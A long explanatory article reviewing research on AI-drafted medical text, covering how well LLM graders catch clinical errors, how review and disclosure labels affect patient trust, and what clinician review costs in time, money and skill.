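Machine checkers cost far less than clinicians. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models with six clinicians as raters of answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The clinicians' ratings cost $9.17 per answer, while those from the most expensive model cost about 12 cents, even in Kinyarwanda, the national language.

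That model, Claude-4.1-Opus, also gave the scores closest to the clinicians', but it matched them on only four of 11 criteria. Gemini-2.5-Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. The best weighted combination of models matched the clinicians on five. Nearly every model gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw bias in some answers, though they did not always agree on which. Most models also favoured long answers far more than the clinicians did, and penalised irrelevant content less than omissions. A checker this lenient would miss the repetition that the eye surgeons spent much of their time deleting.

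Williams and colleagues gave the models simple instructions without Rwandan guidelines, and better instructions might close some of the gap. The study measured ratings on a five-point scale, so it can't show how many dangerous errors a checker would miss. It provides stronger evidence against letting a model decide whether an answer suits local patients.

Farrow and colleagues tested more directly how well errors are detected using rubrics, the lists of criteria that AI graders use in benchmarks such as HealthBench. They copied answers from OpenAI's o3 model, planted one error in each copy, and had the grader score both versions. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and bad triage advice. Clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers, and in 80.3% of their assessments they judged that the error would change diagnosis or management.

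On all three benchmarks, graders most often gave the original and its altered copy the same score. Even a hundredfold dose error could leave the score unchanged. On HealthBench, the original beat its altered copy about 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win, compared with 50% by chance. Graders preferred the original in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, although the clinical reviewers strongly agreed that they could change a patient's care.

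The main cause was that the rubrics did not mention the facts that the errors changed. An expert can write a criterion such as "advises urgent care for chest pain" in advance, but can't list every number that a model might get wrong. This also affects how to interpret HealthBench's finding that physicians no longer improved the newest models' answers, because a physician who corrected a dose might have gained no points for it.

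Checking each claim against web search results found more of the errors but produced many more flags. Farrow and colleagues tried it on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. The system picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, because nobody had verified the originals. Still, a reviewer warned about more than half of all drafts would soon start ignoring the warnings.

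Results also depend heavily on the model. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on German hospital texts. One task was to find harmful errors in letters written for cancer patients. The best combination of model and prompt found 90% of the errors, and the worst found 13%. The worst used MedGemma, Google's medical model. In Aali and colleagues' English-language study, MedGemma had been the best of the untrained open models at grading risk. The combination that found the most errors also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, which suggests that it raised many false alarms.

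Machine checkers have done better on narrower tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between an AI judge and physicians when both sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge that caught errors human reviewers had missed, such as the inclusion of drugs that were not for asthma. A checker can therefore help expert reviewers even if it is too unreliable to replace them. Its value depends on whether it catches the drafting model's errors that reviewers miss.

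### Whether the checker repeats the drafting model's mistakes

A checker may miss a larger share of the errors made by a similar model than of the errors in a test set. Suppose it misses 20% of test errors, and 50 of every 1,000 drafts are faulty. At that rate, ten faulty drafts would get past it, but the actual number could be higher. A model that has learned an outdated vaccination schedule, for example, will probably write it into a draft and then approve it as a checker.

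Tests with planted errors tend to hide this problem. A model asked to plant a wrong dose usually needs information about the right one, which it may lack when it makes the mistake unprompted. It could therefore detect most planted errors while missing many of its own. None of the studies described here compared a checker's detection rates for errors from its own model and errors from a different one.

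The indirect evidence is mixed. In Rwanda, the AI raters agreed with one another more than the clinicians agreed among themselves, and much more than the AI raters agreed with the clinicians. This suggests that the AI raters share leanings, so a second AI opinion is worth less than an independent one. Gemini and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5 favoured answers from their own model families. The other models tested for this did not, and the clinicians' preference for human answers was stronger than any of the models' biases.

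VeriFact used the same Llama model to write the summaries and to judge them, yet its judgments agreed closely with those of clinicians. This is probably because the model was given the relevant notes when judging and did not have to rely on its training. GPT-4o had no comparable source material when it checked its own advice about isotretinoin.

A checker's access to information may therefore matter more than which company built it. To check a visit note, it needs the recording or transcript, and to check advice about vaccines, it needs the current guideline. Using a model from a different developer is a sensible extra precaution. The checker should also not be given information about whether a clinician has approved the text, because GPT-4 readily repeated physicians' diagnoses in Everett and colleagues' trial.

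### What happens to the text without a flag

A flag draws the reviewer's attention to one passage and, by implication, away from the rest. MedVAL even defines its lowest grade as not requiring expert review. The studies of VeriFact, MedVAL and rubrics measured the software's verdicts, but none counted how many errors reviewers caught with its help. That number could be disappointing, as a simple calculation shows.

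Suppose reviewers repair a third of faulty drafts without help, as in the simulation with patient messages, and 90% of those that a checker correctly flags. How many they repair overall then depends on how carefully they read the drafts without a flag.

| Faulty drafts the checker flags | Unflagged faulty drafts the reviewer repairs | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 33% | 33% |
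| 80% | 33% | 79% |
| 80% | 10% | 74% |
| 30% | 33% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 34% |

If reviewers become less vigilant, few extra errors get through with a good checker, because it leaves few faulty drafts unflagged, but with a poor one the hospital loses almost all the safety benefit it paid for. The figures for reviewers are assumptions, but both checkers are realistic, since detection in the German study ranged from 13% to 90%. False alarms could also teach reviewers to dismiss flags. If they repaired only half of the correctly flagged drafts, the detection rate with the good checker would fall from 79% to about 47%.

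Omissions are a particular concern because a tool like VeriFact can mark every sentence in a note as supported even when the note leaves out a drug allergy. The reviewer's screen should state that the software has not looked for missing information. It could also link supported statements to their sources without marking them in green, to encourage reviewers to check the statements rather than treat them as approved.

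Studies of when to show reviewers the checker's flags suggest waiting until the reviewer has read the draft once. This takes longer than going straight to the flagged passages, but it gives the reviewer a chance to notice what the checker missed. Reviewers may read less carefully after a few months, which a hospital can test by planting errors in drafts that the checker has passed.

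## What review does to readers' trust

Most people say they would trust an AI-written health document more if a human had reviewed it. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2024 online survey of 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe. The survey asked how much they would trust documents about clinical trials, depending on how the documents were produced.

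| How the document was written | "A lot" of trust | "A lot" or "some" trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI, without human review | 12.3% | 43.4% |
| AI, with human review | 33.4% | 74.7% |
| Humans, without AI | 39.1% | 85.6% |

In the last column, review closes about three quarters of the gap between AI alone and humans alone. But the documents were hypothetical, so nobody read one or decided whether to act on it. Each person also rated all three options, and "without any human review" probably sounds worse next to an option with review. The survey did not define trust or specify whether the reviewer was a doctor or a copy editor.

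The survey is better evidence of what patients want. Human involvement was at least somewhat important to 95.0% of them and very important to 67.0%. Yet 66.9% also agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", so at least a third of respondents agreed with that statement and also considered human involvement very important. Some people may want a human involved for reasons other than catching errors, such as having someone to hold responsible. The respondents were panel volunteers who answered in English, even in Italy and Germany, so other patients may feel differently.

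### The same advice under different labels

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people that tested the effect of an authorship label by keeping the text the same and changing only its supposed author. Participants read four short online exchanges, each a medical question and its answer, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Each participant saw only one label, which attributed the answers to a human physician, to AI, or to both.

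In the first experiment, people rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when the label named only a physician. The effect was small, at just under 0.3 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the "human" group would give a higher reliability rating than one from the "human + AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People rated advice labelled "human + AI" no higher than advice labelled "AI". The second experiment, with a representative British sample, had the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI was involved.

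In the second experiment, the combined label described a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had "revised and supplemented", which is close to expert review. This was the only accurate label, because ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them. This means people rated the advice higher when the label left out the AI's role.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much people trust medical answers with no label showing who wrote them. They took questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten unlabelled answers. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.26 for the accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the less accurate ones and 3.85 for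 the doctors' answers. Trust in the less accurate AI answers did not differ significantly from trust in either of the other groups.

Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been reasonable. An answer fell into that group if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, and "maybe" covered advice that was open to debate or depended on the situation. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, they judged the AI's accuracy about equal to the doctors'. It is still worrying that people were about as willing to follow the "low accuracy" answers as they were to follow the doctors' answers.

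### Why these results can all be true

In both the survey and the labelling experiments, people preferred a human alone to AI with human review. Compared with AI alone, review raised the share of people with at least some trust by 31 percentage points in the survey, but made no measurable difference in the experiments by Reis and colleagues.

The most likely reason is that the survey respondents could compare the options. Seeing "with human review" next to "without any human review" makes the review easy to notice, but someone who sees only the combined label may mainly notice that a chatbot was involved. The participants in the experiments also had a sensible answer in front of them, so they could judge its content as well as its author.

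The unlabelled experiment is consistent with both results, because people can prefer a human author and still fail to recognise one. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, people were right only about half the time when they tried to tell the doctors' answers from the AI's.

A patient who opens one message with one label is much like the participants in the labelling experiments, so the survey probably overstates how much a review label would affect that patient's trust. The survey may better predict how people choose between two health apps when only one advertises that doctors check its answers.

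### Patients and their own doctors

In Ramjee and colleagues' CataractBot pilot with 55 participants, users attributed their trust in the chatbot to expert verification. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these patients and attendants were dealing with a real operation, and the patient's own surgeon usually checked the answers. They could also see the mark on an answer change once the surgeon had verified it. But everyone used the same version of the bot, so the pilot can't show how much they would have trusted it without verification. Users' reports also don't show whether they doubted the answers they should have doubted.

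The largest study of labels on patient portal messages is *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023. Respondents read invented exchanges about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either clinicians or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, and two physicians had checked the AI replies and made minimal changes. Regardless of who wrote the reply, the researchers randomly assigned it a label naming a human author, a label naming AI, or no label.

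People preferred the AI replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, but preferred the human label to the AI label by 0.13 points. Satisfaction was high regardless of labeling, at 82.0% with the human label, 81.0% with no label and 78.0% with the AI label. Disclosing AI did not lower satisfaction more for the possible cancer than for the refill. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information (2025)* found the same pattern for trust in a smaller study, where people trusted the AI's text more but trusted a human label more than an AI label.

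Results did not differ between the human label and no label, which suggests that patients assume a person wrote the message unless told otherwise. A hospital that sends AI drafts without a label is therefore relying on patients' trust in its clinicians. The experiment had no separate label for messages that AI drafted and a clinician approved, which is the label most hospitals would need. It also didn't include replies with planted errors.

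Disclosing AI use can affect how people see the doctor as well as the message. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 American adults, people rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic when told the physician used AI, even for administrative work. For administrative AI, the trustworthiness rating fell from 3.88 to 3.66. However, the participants were judging a stranger, and a patient who has seen the same doctor for years has much more information to judge by.

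### When readers doubt correct advice

A text's content can affect belief as much as its label. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults in July 2025 to judge advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice matched common expectations, and some was accurate but surprising. One surprising answer recommended acid reflux treatment for chest discomfort in a person unlikely to be having a heart attack.

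People rated the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Expected advice scored 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, a gap of about the same size. That gap was 0.20 points for a question about diet and 0.48 for one about chest discomfort. Doubting reassurance about chest pain is sensible when it comes from someone who can't examine the patient, but it also means people may reject a correct answer when it matters most.

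Patients may find a draft less believable after a doctor corrects it if the accurate advice is surprising. A short explanation might help more than the doctor's name, though Landrum and colleagues didn't test one.

A doctor's name won't reassure everyone either. People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less benevolent, than other people did. Both correlations were weak, but a "reviewed by a doctor" label could still put off some of the readers a hospital most wants to reach.

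### Whether a review label helps readers spot errors

Higher trust is useful only if the text deserves it. To test a review label properly, researchers would have to put it on both sound and faulty texts and compare the effects. Raising trust only in the sound texts would help readers judge which advice to rely on, while raising it equally in both would make them more likely to follow dangerous advice. No published study appears to have run this test with a label stating that AI drafted a health text and a doctor reviewed it.

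The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Shekar and colleagues. They told 100 people that the answers they were about to read came from a doctor, from AI, or from a "Doctor assisted by AI". Each person rated ten answers under one of these labels, regardless of the true source. The table shows average trust out of 5, and the last column is the score for accurate AI answers minus the score for less accurate ones.

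| Label | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Gap between AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" | 4.15 | 4.55 | 4.09 | 0.46 |
| "AI" | 3.87 | 4.10 | 3.93 | 0.17 |
| "Doctor assisted by AI" | 3.75 | 4.10 | 4.01 | 0.09 |

People trusted accurate AI answers significantly more when they were labelled "Doctor" than when they carried either of the other two labels. They trusted the doctors' own answers significantly more under "Doctor" than under "Doctor assisted by AI", but not significantly more than under the third label. The labels did not significantly affect trust in the less accurate AI answers, or how willing people were to follow any of the advice.

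The gap in trust between good and doubtful answers was widest under a doctor's name, but this doesn't show that the name helps people recognise good advice. The researchers tested the labels separately for each type of answer and did not report a test of whether the gap itself changed. With only about 33 people per label, the effect on less accurate answers could have been real but too small to detect. The gap was narrowest under "Assisted by AI", the label closest to expert review, where readers trusted good and doubtful answers almost equally. However, that label suggests a doctor who writes with some help, rather than one who checks a finished draft.

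A label disclosing AI use can make readers less discerning. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science posts, some correct and some false, with and without such a label. With the label, people found the correct posts less credible and the false ones more credible. The experiment tested AI labels on social media, so it doesn't show what effect a label saying a doctor had reviewed the text would have.

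Readers also have trouble judging accuracy even when they have the means to check. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) gave 338 students and 563 online workers a patient's original discharge instructions beside a GPT-4o version. In half the cases, the AI version had errors in three places. People trusted the correct versions more, but accuracy affected trust less among those who relied heavily on AI in daily life. Putting key passages in bold did not help. Patients at home usually have no second text to compare and would probably do worse. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* found that the format of false medical information affected how credible people thought it was, and that experience with technology gave no protection.

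If every message carries the same "reviewed by a doctor" label, the label can't help readers tell faulty messages from sound ones. It should justify only a modest change in their trust in the messages overall. Suppose 5% of drafts are faulty, and reviewers fix a third of those without introducing new errors. The share of sound messages rises from 95% to 96.7%, and 33 of every 1,000 labeled messages are still faulty.

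CataractBot marks each answer as unverified, rejected or verified, which gives readers more information than the same label on every answer would. If the experts catch most errors, the marks should help readers match their trust to each answer's accuracy. If the experts approve most of the faulty answers, the green tick for verified answers will make those errors more credible than if they had stayed unverified.

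Researchers could run a direct experiment without much difficulty by randomly giving people a sound or a faulty reply, with or without the review label, and measuring their trust and what they would do next. If the label raised trust in sound replies by 0.28 standard deviations, about the size of the effects Reis and colleagues found, and did not change trust in faulty ones, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 1,600 people reading one reply each. The faulty replies should include errors that a patient could notice, such as the wrong medicine, and errors that only a clinician would recognise.

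### How to word the label

Until someone runs that experiment, a hospital can at least make sure its label is true. UC San Diego includes the words "reviewed and edited" by default, which doesn't ensure that they are true.

The wording that patients at Duke liked best has a similar problem. Of the 893 people who ranked five possible disclosures, 33% put the shortest one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Cavalier and colleagues reported that their health system was adopting it. But if AI wrote the whole reply and Dr. T. only sent it, this wording reverses their roles, and it omits whether anyone checked the content. Patients may have preferred it partly because it makes the AI's role sound small.

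Small changes to the wording of an AI label may make little difference to readers. In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults posts from the CDC, the US public health agency, for *The Disclosure Dilemma*. Posts labelled "edited by AI" lost about as much credibility as posts labelled "generated by AI", although people had made all of them. Long and colleagues cite earlier work by Altay and Gilardi in which the loss of credibility disappeared once people read an explanation of AI's limited role.

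Describing what the doctor did seems more promising. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine eye consultations in which an AI system suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the decision averaged 4.87 out of 7 when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together. It averaged 5.35 when the doctor assessed the images first, which was not significantly different from 5.17 when the doctor used no AI. The participants read a full description of a consultation rather than a one-line label, and the study concerned diagnosis, not drafted text. But it suggests that patients care about the doctor's independent judgement, which also protects them from a bad draft. A hospital should tell patients about this independent assessment only if its doctors actually do it.

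An accurate label would cover who checked the text, what they compared it with, and whether they did so before the reader received it. Nobody has tested the example wordings below on patients.

| What happened | Possible label |
|---|---|
| A doctor checked a reply against the record before sending it | "AI drafted this reply. Dr Lee checked it against your medical record before sending it." |
| A doctor read the reply but did not open the record | "AI drafted this reply. Dr Lee read it but did not check it against your medical record." |
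| A pharmacist checked a leaflet against a guideline | "AI drafted this leaflet. A pharmacist checked it against the June 2026 guideline. It may not suit your own condition or medicines." |
| A chatbot answered and no doctor has checked yet | "AI wrote this answer. A doctor has not checked it yet. We will tell you if it needs correcting." |
| Experts check only a random sample | "AI wrote this page. Experts check one page in ten, and have not checked this one." |

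Few doctors would want to send the second label, which is a good reason to open the record. The software should add a statement about checking only after the reviewer confirms it, because a statement added by default will eventually be false. When the reader is waiting for verification, the label also needs to include instructions for urgent questions.

Patients seem able to handle some detail. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, participants wanted to know an AI tool's accuracy and limitations, and whether clinicians recommended it. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, 84.2% of participants found labels about AI devices easy to understand, but about 27% said reading them was too mentally demanding. Duke's patients also preferred the shortest wording, so a sentence or two with a link to more detail would be a sensible compromise.

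Setting aside any legal duty to disclose AI use, leaving it out of the label avoids the small loss of trust but risks damaging trust if readers find out later. In Long and colleagues' experiment, early disclosure lowered message credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and people learned slightly less. The researchers describe this as 17% less knowledge, but their model implies 17% lower odds of a correct answer, or about three percentage points when people get 79% of the questions right. Participants who saw unlabelled posts and then read that the CDC had hidden its use of AI rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower than those who had known from the start.

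The label also affects whom readers blame. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows (2026)*, an AI assistant helped find and correct errors in a human adviser's work. When errors appeared, people mainly lost trust in the adviser and gave the AI little credit. Patients may likewise lose trust in the doctor whose name is on a faulty reply. Doctors should therefore be able to see the exact label before the text goes out and remove their name from anything they have not checked.

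## What review costs in time, money, delay and skill

Hospitals mostly introduce drafting software to save clinicians time, but checking a draft against the patient's record also takes time. To find out whether a draft saves time overall, a hospital has to subtract the minutes spent reading, checking and correcting it from the minutes a clinician would have spent writing. Review time costs wages and can keep patients waiting. Review also takes concentration, and in the long run it may change how well clinicians work unaided, how well they remember their patients and what the medical record contains. Researchers have good data on how long review takes but much less on its long-run effects.

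### Time spent on drafted replies

At UC San Diego in 2023, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get access to AI drafts either immediately or three weeks later. They also compared them with 70 physicians who had no drafts. The researchers used software logs of 10,679 replies to measure how long physicians read before starting a reply, and how long they then took to write and send it.

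Physicians with access to drafts spent 21.8% longer reading (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), and their replies were 17.9% longer. They also spent 5.9% less time writing, but that could be due to chance. The changes in time amounted to a few seconds. Among physicians who got drafts immediately, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds by the second three-week period, while median writing time fell from 70 to 65 seconds.

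Stanford's pilot that summer found no time saving either. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, compared 162 clinicians' times over five weeks with their times in an earlier five-week period. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. Clinicians who replied more often used a smaller share, so the figure across all replies was only about 14%. The average time from opening a message to sending the reply rose by 12 seconds. Judging from the published spread, the true change could be from about 6 seconds saved to 29 seconds lost.

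The average time saved across all replies can be smaller than the saving on the few drafts that clinicians use. But clinicians also spend time reading the drafts they reject. If each draft adds five seconds of reading and clinicians use one in five, each used draft has to save 25 seconds to break even.

Use was low in other early deployments. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists one where clinicians used 12% of drafts. At UW Health the figure was 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, published in May 2026, still describes the measured time savings as inconsistent.

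Low use doesn't fully explain the lack of time savings. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, used drafts for 58% of messages. They wrote faster but took longer to read, so the total time was similar.

### Relief without a time saving

Many clinicians feel less burdened when they have drafts, even when the logs show no time saved. Among the 73 Stanford clinicians who answered surveys before and after the pilot, the average task-load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. These clinicians had expected the drafts to save time, and after the pilot they still tended to believe the drafts had done so. A hospital therefore can't rely on clinicians' impressions to judge whether a tool saves time.

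Clinicians seem to distinguish somewhat between saving effort and saving time. In a survey of 40 primary care clinicians that Hu and colleagues summarise, 72% thought AI drafts could reduce mental effort, while 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox. Some UC San Diego physicians valued having a starting point and a kinder tone. Editing a rough reply may be less tiring than writing one from scratch.

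The Stanford evidence for relief is weaker than the evidence on time. The pilot had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys. Primary care pharmacists strongly recommended the tool and primary care nurses did not, but only a handful of each responded. Neither the Stanford nor the UC San Diego study counted errors in the replies clinicians sent, so some of the relief could come from clinicians checking drafts less carefully than they should.

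### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

The Dartmouth team led by Seegmiller estimated the editing burden without timing anyone. Their software compares a draft, sentence by sentence, with the reply a clinician wrote to the same message. It counts what the clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it to produce their own reply, and combines the two into one score.

The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain. About 20% of its draft content matched the clinician's reply, and it covered about 43% of what the clinician had written. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the combined score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced editing by slightly less, 24%.

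The measure probably overstates the work, because a clinician can accept a sensible sentence they would not have written. It also counts additions and deletions equally, although deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. A news item in Patient Care describes the research as an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, but about 144,000 of those were training data. The Gemini result comes from 100 partly synthetic messages, and the comparison between clinicians comes from 40 of those messages.

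The study also found that drafts take so long to review partly because they include material that clinicians often leave out. Small models without special training or prompting included a treatment plan in 82% of their replies, compared with 19% for clinicians, and some kind of medical assessment in 89%, compared with 34%. The reviewer has to check or delete this extra material. A model that asked the patient a question instead, as clinicians often did, would give the reviewer less to verify.

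### Time saved and lost with AI scribes

AI scribes could save more time than tools that draft replies, because a visit note usually takes longer to write. But few studies report how long the notes take to edit. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, though the time varied between products.

Editing seems to be quicker in live use, at least for most notes. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (2026), from a European health system, reports a median editing time of 93 seconds and a mean of 226 seconds, excluding the roughly 42% of notes with no recorded edits. The mean is higher because a minority of notes took far longer than the rest. Clinicians did not get noticeably faster after the first two months.

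A few bad drafts can use up the time saved on many good ones. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small palliative care pilot, two of 19 drafts needed more than an hour of editing, and the residents abandoned them. The time comparison excluded these two drafts, so it overstates how fast the scribe was.

To measure the net effect, researchers have to compare clinicians' total documentation time with and without a scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to use DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual methods. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin that gave 66 practitioners the Abridge scribe in three randomly assigned waves.

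Two larger or longer studies are observational. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* summarises an April 2026 JAMA study that compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at five institutions. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians in a three-month pilot with similar colleagues.

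| Study | Change in time with a scribe | Work after hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, randomised | Time in notes: Nabla −9.5%; DAX −1.7%, not significant | Not among the main results |
| Afshar and Baumann, randomised | Time in notes: −20 minutes per eight-hour day | −11 minutes, not significant |
| Mass General Brigham, observational | Documentation: −16 minutes a day; all record use: −13 minutes | No significant difference |
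| Pearlman and colleagues, observational | All record use: −2.4 minutes per appointment | No reduction found |

These figures already include the time clinicians spent on review, so scribes can save time overall. The savings are modest and depend on the product and the user. UCLA's physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which dilutes any effect. In the JAMA study, clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but they may have been the people the software suited best. Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues (2026) found in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* that the vast majority of users thought they were saving time, but physicians who had been spending relatively long on notes actually saved the most. O'Kane and colleagues add that studies with financial ties to the product reported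 time savings more consistently than those without.

The evidence for reduced strain is stronger for scribes than for drafted replies because it includes randomised comparisons. At UCLA, task load fell by about 40 points out of 400 with DAX compared with usual care, and by 32 with Nabla, though the second result just missed statistical significance. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Everyone knew who had a scribe, which can influence survey answers. Still, clinicians seem to value scribes for more than the time they save. The JAMA study's senior author thinks the time savings are too small to explain the fall in burnout that earlier studies reported.

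### When checking takes as long as writing

The time savings in these studies depend on how carefully clinicians reviewed the drafts. Suppose a doctor uses a scribe for 8 of 16 patients in a day and saves 16 minutes. That is two minutes per scribed note, so two more minutes of checking each note would cancel the saving. UCLA's physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", so a hospital can't safely assume the extra checking is unnecessary.

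Drafted replies leave even less time for review. Before the pilot, Stanford's clinicians took an average of 147 seconds to write a reply once they had read the message. Clinicians in the VeriFact study took about as long (2.4 minutes) to check a single statement against a hospital record. The three pharmacists who checked GPT-4o's advice on isotretinoin needed 18 minutes for one reply, about four times as long as a Stanford clinician spent reading and answering a message.

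Both comparisons exaggerate the problem for a doctor who knows the patient. The VeriFact clinicians were searching strangers' records and the pharmacists were looking for published evidence, whereas a family doctor can often confirm a medicine or a diagnosis from memory. But the doctor would have written the reply from memory too, so the draft saves little besides typing. The eye surgeons in *Editing with AI* saved almost no time on drafts they changed by hand.

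Checking every statement in a draft may take clinicians more time than the draft saves, but skimming to save time lets more errors through. Shorter drafts ease the problem, since a reply with four claims takes less checking than one with 16. Links from each statement to its source in the record would also help, as long as reviewers open them. Otherwise, a clinician can write the reply unaided, which is often the quickest safe choice for a short answer about a patient they know well.

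### Turning the minutes into money

Before Stanford's pilot, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care took an average of 211 seconds per reply. During the pilot, they each sent 102 replies in 35 days. At those rates, ten such clinicians would send about 870 replies a month and spend 51 hours on them. At an assumed wage of $120 an hour, that time would cost about $6,120, a rough estimate of the clinic's monthly cost of review.

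The table shows how drafts could change that total. The second and third rows assume that every message has a draft and that clinicians use one in five, or 174 a month. The 60 seconds saved and the two-minute check are also assumptions.

| Effect of the drafts | Change in staff time per month | Change in wage cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 seconds longer per reply, the average measured for this group at Stanford | +2.2 hours | +$267 |
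| 5 seconds more reading per message, 60 seconds saved on each used draft | −1.7 hours | −$203 |
| As in the row above, plus a two-minute check of each used draft | +4.1 hours | +$493 |

The first figure could easily be due to chance, and all three are small compared with the $6,120, so drafts neither save nor cost this clinic much in wages. More importantly, a two-minute check turns the small saving into a loss. A clinic can redo the sum with its own message counts and pay, and should add benefits, payroll taxes and the price of the software.

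A clinic pays a salaried doctor the same even if they finish 15 minutes earlier, so it gains financially only if it books more patients or cuts paid hours. In the JAMA study, scribe users saw about half an extra patient a week. This brought in $167 a month per clinician, which might not cover the cost of the software.

The University of Wisconsin saved more by replacing human scribes. The number of clinicians with a virtual human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and Afshar and Baumann put the reduction in scribe costs at $4.4 million. Some of the scribes' work may have moved to the clinicians. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a pilot in another setting in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital that replaces human scribes should count the physicians' extra 2.5 minutes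 as well as the scribes' wages.

### How long patients wait

The software adds little delay. At UC San Diego, if a draft took more than four minutes to appear, the physician saw the message without one. The message then waits until someone opens it, and that wait can be much longer than the time it takes to write a reply or review a draft.

Review before release adds little delay to a portal reply, because the patient would have waited for a clinician anyway. It adds far more delay when a chatbot such as CataractBot could have answered at once.

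The Stanford and UC San Diego studies measured clinicians' time at the screen, so they can't show whether patients got replies sooner. A clinic that mainly wants to shorten the wait might do better to improve how it sorts messages. In one deployment mentioned in the scoping review, software that automatically routed messages to staff shortened response times.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who mostly edit AI drafts may get worse at writing and reasoning when they have no draft to start from, though this remains unproven for text. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss after clinicians used medical AI, and it was about colonoscopy.

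Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot polyps. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in procedures done without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not randomly assign the doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

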